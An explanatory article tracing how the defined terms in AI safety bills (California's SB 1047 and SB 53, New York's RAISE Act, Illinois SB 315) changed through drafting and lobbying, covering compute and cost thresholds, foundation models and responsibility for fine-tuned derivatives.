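# How Legal Definitions in AI Safety Bills Changed Through Drafting and Lobbying

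## The bills, their versions and what a definition does

AI safety bills are proposed laws that place duties on the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence models. They are meant to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on a power grid. California's legislature passed the first prominent American bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws. The European Union has a law that covers the same kind of model, and members of Congress have drafted bills.

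The California bills define their terms before setting out duties. The final text of SB 1047, as it appears in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), lists fifteen defined terms before a developer's first obligation. Much of the bargaining was over these definitions.

### How a definition works

When a statute defines a term, a court reads the whole definition in place of the term wherever it appears, whatever the word means elsewhere. Definitions therefore settle who owes a duty, when a duty begins and what counts as a breach. Under SB 1047, only a "developer" had to write a safety protocol, a "safety incident" started a 72-hour reporting deadline, and a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

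Amending a definition can change who a law covers and what it requires, even if the sentence imposing the duties stays the same. Suppose a town passes this ordinance: "The keeper of a large dog shall fence the yard and shall report any escape within a day." It defines a large dog as one over 25 kilograms, and an escape as a dog's leaving the yard alone. A councillor then adds "and bought for more than $2,000" to the definition of a large dog, so a family with a 60-kilogram mastiff from the shelter no longer needs a fence. Another councillor redefines an escape as leaving the yard and biting someone. A breeder who paid more than $2,000 for a large dog still needs a fence, but now has to report the dog getting out only if it bites someone.

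Both edits resemble provisions in the real bills, which include a cost condition as well as a size condition and count some incidents only if they injure someone.

Definitions in a bill can also depend on one another. In the final text of SB 1047, "covered model" is the term for a model large and costly enough to regulate, and the definitions of eight other terms use it, including developer, covered model derivative, critical harm, full shutdown and safety incident. A change to the definition of "covered model" therefore changed the meaning of the other eight terms, even if their own wording stayed the same. A legislature can also give an agency the power to rewrite a definition later, as SB 1047 did for its size thresholds from 2027, and opponents may care about that power as much as about the current wording.

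### Compute, weights, fine-tuning and open-weight models

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to adjust them. These totals are so large that drafters write them as powers of ten. The figure in all the state laws is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

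SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations was a total, not a speed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a committee analysis of California's later bill, misstates it as 10^26 operations "per second". SB 1047 did use a speed in its definition of a computing cluster, which covered linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

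Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data, which changes its weights. It usually takes far less compute than the original training, so people who cannot afford to build a large model can still alter one. They can do so most freely with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. (The bills and their critics mostly use the term "open-source".) Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them or switch them off, which is why the developers and users of open-weight models closely followed the definitions of "derivative" and "shutdown".

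### The texts and their dates

A California bill gets a new printed version each time either house amends it. Before a hearing, committee staff publish an analysis of what the bill would do, what the committee wants changed, and who supports and opposes it. The "enrolled" version is the text that goes to the governor after both houses pass it.

SB 1047 went through twelve versions in seven months, and two rewrites matter most for its definitions. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recast nearly all of the main terms and published its proposed text in full in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to a second set of changes as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and those changes appeared in print on 19 August. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models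 Act* (2024) dates the first Senate vote to 21 May, and Tech Policy Press records the last votes and the veto.

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message partly objected to a definition. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could create "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report and mainly required disclosure. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists seven amended texts, and those from July and September 2025 matter most. The amendments of 5 September sent the bill back to the privacy committee for a hearing six days later, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

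Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, a later law that rewrites one just signed. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought key definitions into line with California's. The Act therefore has two versions, and commentary from 2025 describes the one that never took effect.

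Illinois moved fastest. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill was filed in January 2025 as "BUSINESS-TECH", the style of title Illinois legislators use for placeholder bills, and then sat idle for more than a year. Four floor amendments followed within ten days in May 2026. The Senate adopted all four and passed the bill the same afternoon, which left outsiders little time to comment on the wording. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported the signing in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

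| Date | Text | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener introduces the bill (version 1) |
| 20 March; 8, 16 and 30 April; 16 May 2024 | SB 1047 | Amendments in the Senate (versions 2 to 6) |
| 21 May 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 5 and 20 June; 3 July; 19 and 22 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Amendments in the Assembly (versions 7 to 11) |
| 28 and 29 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Assembly passes it, 48–16; Senate accepts the changes, 30–9 |
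| 3 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Enrolled text (version 12) |
| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoes it |
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 27 February; 27 March; 23 May 2025 | SB 53 | Amendments in the Senate, which passes it 37–0 on 28 May |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act | New York's legislature passes it |
| 8 and 17 July; 2 and 5 September 2025 | SB 53 | Amendments in the Assembly |
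| 12 and 13 September 2025 | SB 53 | Assembly passes it, 59–7; Senate accepts the changes, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs it, a year to the day after his veto |
| 19 December 2025 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs the first text |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |
| 11 to 21 May 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Four Senate floor amendments; Senate passes it, 52–5 |
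| 27 May 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | House passes it, 110–0 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Signing |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act, SB 315 | Both laws take effect |

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has its own category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The federal texts are drafts. The Trump administration wants a single national law instead of differing state laws.

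### Who backed the bills and who fought them

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that promotes the bill and often helps to write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research group concerned with extreme risks; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

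The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 1047, writing for a coalition of trade associations. The list in the June 2024 analysis includes the technology groups TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. It also includes the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which are outside the technology industry. Two organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and Oakland Privacy, took the position "support if amended". The software trade group BSA took the position "oppose unless amended".

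AI companies took different positions on the bills. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 by letter in August 2024. Anthropic asked for changes to it, and a year later became the first large AI company to back SB 53, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for his amendments to SB 53 but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists all three as opponents without noting that condition.

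Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the bill, and it had Republican co-sponsors in both chambers. Only five senators and no representatives voted against the Illinois bill.

### Telling influence from coincidence

It is harder to establish who got a definition changed than what changed. Legislators amend bills on legal advice, to save money or because they have changed their minds, and the printed text does not include their reasons. The evidence of influence falls into three grades.

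The evidence is strongest for *attributed* changes, those that the official record connects with opponents. SB 53 has the clearest example. In September 2025 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways in which the bill had become narrower, under the words "To address opposition concerns". About half of them alter definitions, but the staff did not match each change to the group that wanted it. The connection is looser in a case from June 2024, when the committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the shutdown requirement and, directly below it, explained how its own amendments would rewrite the definition.

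A *requested* change is one that a letter asked for before the bill was changed in that way. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic proposed cutting SB 1047 down to what the company called its "safety core". The August amendments followed, and Pluribus News quoted Wiener as having accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments they proposed", though not all of them. His statement is good evidence that the letter influenced the amendments, but it does not establish which words came from Anthropic, because others were asking for changes in the same weeks. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, credited conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders".

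A change is *coincident* when only the timing suggests a connection. Wiener answered OpenAI's letter on 21 August 2024, and another amended version of SB 1047 appeared the next day. In his answer, preserved by the Longterm Wiki, he remarked that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. Wiener had his own reasons to describe the letter that way, but a letter that asks for no particular wording is poor evidence of where the amended wording came from.

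These records need some care, whatever their grade. Calvin worked for a sponsor, which had an interest in presenting the August concessions as sensible clarifications. Official analyses can also describe outdated bill text. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, reporting on SB 53 as amended on 5 September, reprinted a statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power the September amendments had already removed. Where an analysis conflicts with a bill version, the bill version is better evidence of what the law required.

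Lobbying against a bill could make it stricter. Until June 2024, SB 1047 had a "limited duty exemption", which exempted developers from most of the bill if they certified that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because developers had to certify a model before training it but could not know what it would do until they had trained it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted this argument and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model, including any Chamber members, would have to carry out a risk assessment.

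The same committee turned an optional scheme for outside auditors into compulsory audits from 2028, and the enrolled text moved the start to 2026. The August package was mostly concessions, but it also required developers to publish redacted safety protocols and created penalties for auditors who knowingly misreported. SB 53's drafters instead put audits off until 2030, then dropped them in September 2025. Eight months later, the Illinois legislature voted to require annual audits.

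## Covered model and frontier model: which systems count

SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models", and the enacted state laws regulate "frontier models". Both definitions start from the same threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The drafters changed the accompanying conditions several times, and the changes mattered most for models that are powerful but cheap to train.

### Where 10^26 came from

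The figure comes from the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The number was a stopgap until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. State bills had already adopted it by the time President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

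SB 1047 used the same general compute threshold as Biden's executive order and defined a computing cluster in almost the same way, but it left out the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. The order required companies to report those models from 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Biden's officials evidently thought that a small specialised model could be dangerous, and Newsom later made that kind of model central to his message vetoing SB 1047.

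### The similar-performance clause

In its first months, SB 1047 covered a model that met either of two tests, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised in its analysis of the 20 March text. Either the developer had used more than 10^26 operations, or the model could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as a model of that size on commonly used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The second test addressed a weakness of counting operations. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed number of operations produces a stronger model each year.

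The committee's staff also noticed that the words "in 2024" had been left by mistake in the paragraph with the compute figure, and Wiener agreed to remove them. The 30 April version kept the year in the performance clause, which covered a model trained with enough compute that one could expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". To be covered, a model trained in 2028 would therefore have had to match only what 10^26 operations could achieve four years earlier.

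The Chamber of Commerce's coalition of ten associations attacked the clause in a letter of 8 May 2024, posted by one signatory, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024). The associations wrote that there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause meant in practice, and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. They also objected to treating size as a sign of danger, arguing that small models could be riskier than large ones and that the definition was therefore both too broad and too narrow.

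The complaint about certainty was reasonable because a developer would have had to predict a model's results before training it, as with the limited duty exemption. The bill also did not name the benchmarks, so two careful companies could have reached opposite answers about similar models. Because the point of comparison stayed fixed at 2024, the clause would also have covered more ordinary models every year, including some from small companies and universities.

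The complaint about size is hard to reconcile with it, though. The performance clause was the only part of the definition that could cover a model because of its capabilities. It would not have caught all of the "small but malicious models" the associations mentioned, since a narrow tool for designing pathogens might do badly on general benchmarks. But deleting the clause would make the definition depend more on size, which the same letter called a poor guide to risk.

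The clause was gone by 18 June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out a definition that did not cover models based on their performance. The removal falls somewhere between a requested change and a coincident one, because the associations had attacked the clause a few weeks earlier but opposed the whole bill and offered no substitute wording.

The deletion mattered for cheap but capable models. Suppose a company plans to spend $30 million training a model in 2026. Training will take 4×10^25 operations, but the company expects better methods to make the model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The April wording covers this model, so the company must either certify that the model lacks hazardous capabilities or write a safety protocol and build in the means to shut the model down. The company has none of these obligations under the June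 wording, however capable the model turns out to be.

### The $100 million test

The June text changed the second condition and required a model to meet both conditions, whereas meeting either one had previously been enough. Under the new condition, the compute had to cost more than $100 million at the "average market price of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed it. Heavy fine-tuning of a covered model could also produce a new covered model.

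The test counted only the cost of computation, not salaries or data. A company that owned its chips had to work out what renting the same computing power would have cost. Because the test used prices at the start of training, a later fall in prices could exempt only models that had not yet begun training.

The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes times the hourly price of a chip. A chip running at roughly 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million. On these assumptions, a model just over the compute threshold also passes the cost test.

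The bill only narrowly covers the model. If the rental price fell 28%, to $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost $100 million, and at any lower price the bill would not cover the model. If rental prices fell by 30% a year, they would reach that level in about eleven months.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Training compute needed to meet both tests |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | just over 10^26 |
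| $2.00 | $139 million | just over 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | just over 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | just over 1.44×10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | just over 2.88×10^26 |

Faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic have the same effect as cheaper chips. Training a model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones usually doubles the speed on older chips, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov mentions in a forum discussion of Anthropic's training compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The June definition counted "integer or floating-point operations" of any precision. At $2 an hour and twice the speed, 10^26 operations cost about $69 million, so a developer might have taken a model out of the bill's coverage by changing its number format.

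The committee's staff presented the dollar floor as protection for smaller companies. They wrote that it was "baked into the definition" and that only the legislature could change it. But a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, was to update the compute figure every year from 2027 so that the definition applied to the models most likely to enable critical harms. A later text from the California Legislature gave this job to the Government Operations Agency and required a board to approve the agency's regulations.

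The cost floor defeated much of the purpose of letting the agency change the compute threshold. If officials found in 2027 that models trained with 3×10^25 operations could help people build weapons, they could lower the threshold to that level. But at $2 an hour, such a training run costs about $42 million, which is below the floor, so the models would still not count. At that price, no model trained with less than 7.2×10^25 operations could count, whatever the agency decided. The agency could raise the threshold freely but effectively lower it only a little, and falling prices would have limited it further.

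### Newsom's objection and the case for counting operations

Newsom's "false sense of security" argument was about the models that the definition left out. His veto message also objected to the ones it included. The bill's standards applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large system doing basic tasks faced the same strict standards as one doing something dangerous. The associations had made both complaints in their May letter, that the definition was too narrow and too broad. Newsom may not have got them from the letter, since many other people were making the same points by September.

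The first objection is a slightly strange reason for a veto. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is a bill that covers more models, which the trade associations strongly opposed. The second objection points towards regulating the uses of AI rather than the models.

Supporters of compute thresholds usually defend them as a practical test, without claiming that computing operations are dangerous in themselves. A developer plans its training compute in advance and can count it during training, but it can measure capability only once the model exists. A high threshold also exempts most startups and universities without anyone having to define them. But compute becomes a worse measure as training methods improve, and a definition that relies on compute alone can't correct for this.

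*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, took a middle position, treating thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's properties and its effects after release. It found compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but better combined with other measures for most purposes. It also advised lawmakers to plan for both updating a threshold's value and replacing the metric itself.

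SB 53's drafters accepted Newsom's point about small models but deferred acting on it. The September 2025 text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises the law's "clear and narrow scope" but says its definition of a frontier model could be improved.

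A narrow definition is easier to defend in SB 53 than in SB 1047, because the newer law mostly requires disclosure. If its definition misses a dangerous small model, the public loses some information. Under SB 1047, the developer of such a model would have been exempt from the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

### SB 53's two-step definition

The version of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on broad data, built to produce general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

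The enacted wording, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, also counts operations from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.) A developer therefore cannot claim to be below the threshold by stopping the first stage at 9×10^25 operations and doing the rest as reinforcement learning.

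This definition doesn't depend on the cost of training, because the drafters moved the financial test from the model to the company's annual revenue. Cheaper computing can therefore no longer take a model out of the law. If anything, it brings models in, because more developers can afford 10^26 operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, warns of "scope creep" as more models cross the threshold.

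SB 53 also narrows the definition by requiring a frontier model to be a foundation model. SB 1047 covered any AI model that met its size and cost tests. Under SB 53, a model trained only on protein data is probably not a frontier model at any size, because its training data is not broad and its output is not general. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly out of concern about specialised models, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, excludes most of them.

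Between July and September 2025, the drafters also moved the compute threshold from the definition of a "large developer" to individual models. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was adding an annual revenue test of $100 million to that definition. A company could qualify because of one very large model and then owe duties for its smaller foundation models too. After the change, each model had to exceed 10^26 operations itself. In September, the committee listed the exclusion of foundation models below the threshold among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

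The table applies the drafts' definitions to three hypothetical models, all made by the same company. The company has enough revenue to qualify under SB 53 and has already trained a general model with 5×10^26 operations.

| Model | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General; 4×10^25 operations; $30 million; matches a 2024 model trained with 10^26 | In | Out | In | Out |
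| General; 1.2×10^26 operations; $80 million | In | Out | In | In |
| Protein data only; 2×10^26 operations; $200 million | In | In | Out | Out |

### How the definition fits the models of 2026

In early 2025, leading models seemed likely to routinely pass 10^26 operations soon. Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that its Sonnet 3.7 model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26-operation model, but that future models would be much bigger. The software developer Simon Willison quoted Mollick's note about this.

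On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, used under 10^26 operations in training. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so the figure can fairly be compared with SB 53's threshold.

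Models at the frontier in the ordinary sense are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53. When Anthropic releases one, the law does not require it to publish the transparency report required for a new frontier model, though the company can do so voluntarily.

The law still covers Anthropic if any of its models exceeds the threshold, and "most" suggests that some do. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above 10^26, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that several earlier Opus models are below it. This is an outsider's inference, but if it is roughly right, the September 2025 exclusion was a much larger concession than it looked. Under the July wording, one model above the threshold could have brought the company's smaller models under the law too, whereas the enacted wording leaves out most of a leading developer's releases for the year.

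Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which suggests that the gap will widen. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations and that training methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. On those guesses, matching Fable 5.0 would now take about 10^26 operations, and after any further improvement the law would not cover an equally capable model. In 2024 the trade associations predicted that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year, which was too pessimistic, but the problem they described is real.

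Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models exceed the compute threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3×10^26 operations, and lowered the estimate after the disclosure. Anyone who had relied on such an estimate to decide which models SB 53 covered would have been wrong.

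Developers have begun to discuss measures that don't count operations. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would hold back at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their coding and scientific problem-solving. Still, loss measures performance, and two of the largest developers are now considering using it to limit themselves, two years after California's legislators dropped a performance test from SB 1047.

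### Who can update the definition

SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, every year from 1 January 2027. The Department must consider comparable federal and international thresholds (the European Union's is 10^25) and align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. It must also consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold lets developers tell early, but the Claude estimates suggest that outsiders would have difficulty verifying whether a developer is covered.

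The Department took public comments until 1 June 2026. The first report is not due until 1 January 2027, and California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature showed no filing as of August 2026 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

Newsom's office published recommendations from the Government Operations Agency on 18 November 2026, but these are not the report that SB 53 requires. As summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include baseline standards for "all AI companies", independent testing and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The summary gives no new compute figure. If the legislature applied baseline standards to every AI company, a model's training compute would no longer decide whether its developer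 had any safety duties, though it could still decide which further duties applied.

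## Derivative model: who answers for copies and fine-tuned versions

A law that places duties on a model's developer has to define who the developer is after someone else changes the model. SB 1047 did this through the term "derivative model", which became "covered model derivative" in June 2024. The original developer remained responsible for derivatives. Once a changed model no longer counted as a derivative, the person who had changed it was supposed to become responsible for it, with their own safety protocol, audits and incident reports.

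Open-weight models made it hard to assign responsibility for altered versions, because the original developer may never hear about most of them. A developer that must answer for every version may decide not to release its model. But if its responsibility ends at the first alteration, it can release a dangerous model with safeguards that someone else can remove for little money.

### Three tests for fine-tuning

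Until June 2024, the definition of a derivative model excluded only "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model". Any model built on another was therefore a derivative, however much further training it had received. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that the original developer might still be responsible for a released model after somebody else had spent tens of millions of dollars making it more intelligent. The post described this as a weird thing to do, since anyone with that much compute should probably train their own model.

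The 5 June text added a second exclusion from the definition of a derivative, for models fine-tuned with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. The AI blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "The Big Fix" and said he had suggested essentially the same rule, so the change had been requested, though on a blog and not in a lobbying letter. He reasoned that below 25% the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences.

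A percentage test works only if the fine-tuner knows how much compute was used to train the original model. The June text therefore required developers who allowed fine-tuning to provide enough information for fine-tuners to work out whether they had exceeded the threshold. In practice, a developer would have had to disclose its training compute, which companies often keep secret.

The 25% test also left a gap. A fine-tuned model that met the test was no longer a derivative, but it became a covered model only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. The definition did not specify whether the original developer's compute counted towards the fine-tuner's total. Zvi read the test as passing responsibility to the fine-tuner, which was surely the aim, but a fine-tuner could have argued that nobody was responsible.

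Two weeks later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed number. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations now created a new covered model, and the fine-tuner became its developer. A copy fine-tuned with no more than that was a derivative. (At exactly 3×10^25 operations, a model would have been both.)

The committee's analysis doesn't explain why it dropped the percentage. A fixed number is easier to apply, because a fine-tuner doesn't need to know exactly how much compute the original took. But as models grow, a fixed number becomes a smaller share of the original compute. The two tests set the same threshold for an original trained with 1.2×10^26 operations, since a quarter of that is 3×10^25. For an original trained with 10^27, the percentage test would shift responsibility to the fine-tuner at 2.5×10^26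 operations, while the fixed test does so at 3×10^25, or 3% of the original compute. The European Union later chose a relative test, set at one-third.

In August the drafters added a condition that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million at market prices. Calvin presented this as protection for open-source developers but did not name the group that had asked for it. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold of 3×10^25, but only the legislature could change the $10 million. Under the August amendments, a person also became a developer only if they did the whole amount of fine-tuning themselves, because an open-weight model might already have received an unknown amount from other people. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop groups from splitting up a large run to avoid the rule.

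The $10 million floor made almost no difference at 2024 prices, because anyone who reached the compute threshold of 3×10^25 operations would already have spent more than that. At $2 per chip-hour, that many operations cost about $42 million. Zvi quoted rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million to $110 million for 10^26 operations, which would put the cost of reaching the threshold at $21 million to $33 million. The floor protected fine-tuners mainly against a later cut in the threshold or a steep fall in compute prices.

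The table follows one model through the changes. A company trains it with 2×10^26 operations, and another company fine-tunes it with 4×10^25.

| Text | Test | Result | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | Is the model entirely independently trained? | No, so it is a derivative | Original developer |
| 5 June 2024 | Did fine-tuning use more than 25% of the original compute, here 5×10^25? | No, it used 20%, so the model is still a derivative | Original developer |
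| 20 June 2024 | Did fine-tuning use at least 3×10^25? | Yes, so it is a new covered model | Fine-tuner |
| August 2024 | Did it also cost more than $10 million? | Yes, about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour | Fine-tuner |

The original developer kept some responsibility in the last two rows. The fine-tuner became responsible for the new model, but the enrolled text still required the original developer to plan for fine-tuning before release. Its safety protocol had to address the possibility that someone could use its model to create another covered model capable of causing a critical harm.

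### The copying loophole

The committee's staff found that the 5 June text let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by copying its own model. The bill exempted derivatives from most requirements, and its definition of a derivative included "a modified or unmodified copy" without requiring that the copy belong to someone else. A developer could train a model, copy the weights to other machines and claim that the copy was exempt.

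A court might well have rejected this trick, because the text still placed duties on the developer of "the nonderivative version" and required that developer not to release a model if someone could use a derivative of it to cause a critical harm. But the loophole was easy to close, and the committee rewrote the duties to apply to "covered models and covered model derivatives" and made developers responsible for both.

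The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk now explicitly covered derivatives, including altered versions as well as exact copies. A developer that tested its model, altered it and then released the altered version could no longer avoid the ban by calling that version a derivative.

### Could an original developer make its model safe against fine-tuning?

Staff had doubts about the 3×10^25 threshold even as they proposed it. For a model just above 10^26 operations, the original developer would have to answer for fine-tuning that used almost a third of the original compute, and staff wrote in the analysis, "It is not clear that this is possible."

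As evidence, it compared the amount of data used to train a model with the amount needed to start changing its behaviour. Leaked specifications, which the staff considered roughly right, put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI's own guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff converted to about 200,000 tokens.

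For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens. On these figures, fine-tuning can start to change a model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth of the compute used in its original training. For the smallest covered models, the bill set the threshold at 30% of the original compute, which is nearly 20 million times as much.

The comparison has a weakness, because a change in behaviour need not be dangerous. A hundred examples might alter a model's tone or stop it refusing requests, but they are unlikely to add knowledge of virology that it lacks. But if a model already has the knowledge to help someone make a weapon, removing its refusals may be enough to make it dangerous.

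Probably no threshold would have solved this. If responsibility passed to the fine-tuner at 200,000 tokens, every hobbyist who adapted a covered model would become a developer and need an annual audit. With a threshold of 3×10^25 operations, the original developer would have to plan for a huge range of changes by strangers. The committee kept that threshold and proposed letting the new Frontier Model Division revise it from 2027, once there was better evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

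Zvi defended holding the original developer responsible for versions with small changes. If any fine-tuning ended that responsibility, he argued, open-weight developers would face effectively no rules, because they could add safeguards that were trivial to undo. That seems right to the extent that the developer can foresee the change. The bill also required less than the staff's phrase "guaranteeing the safety" of a model suggests. Its standard was reasonable assurance in June and became reasonable care in August. Calvin added that the original developer would not be liable for a bad actor's version if the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

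### A gap in the enrolled text

The cost floor added in August had a side effect that the sponsors almost certainly did not intend. In its July summary of the bill, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the fine-tuned type of derivative as a copy fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations. In the enrolled text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this part of the definition caps the compute at 3×10^25 operations and also requires it to cost more than $10 million.

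The drafters had put the same floor into the definition of a covered model, where it made sense because it spared people with small budgets from becoming developers. In the definition of a derivative, the floor is counterproductive because it relieves the original developer of responsibility for cheap fine-tuned versions without making anyone else responsible for them.

| Fine-tuning compute | Costs more than $10 million | Costs $10 million or less |
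|---|---|---|
| Below 3×10^25 | Derivative: original developer responsible | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |
| Above 3×10^25 | New covered model: fine-tuner responsible | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |

Suppose someone spends $500 fine-tuning an open-weight covered model until it stops refusing to discuss nerve agents. The fine-tuning is far too small to create a new covered model and too cheap to create a derivative under this part of the definition. At $2 per chip-hour, that part covers only fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and about $42 million, which hardly anyone does. The gap above 3×10^25 operations is less pressing. The earlier fine-tuner, who used 4×10^25 operations, would fall into it only if chips rented for $0.36 an hour or less.

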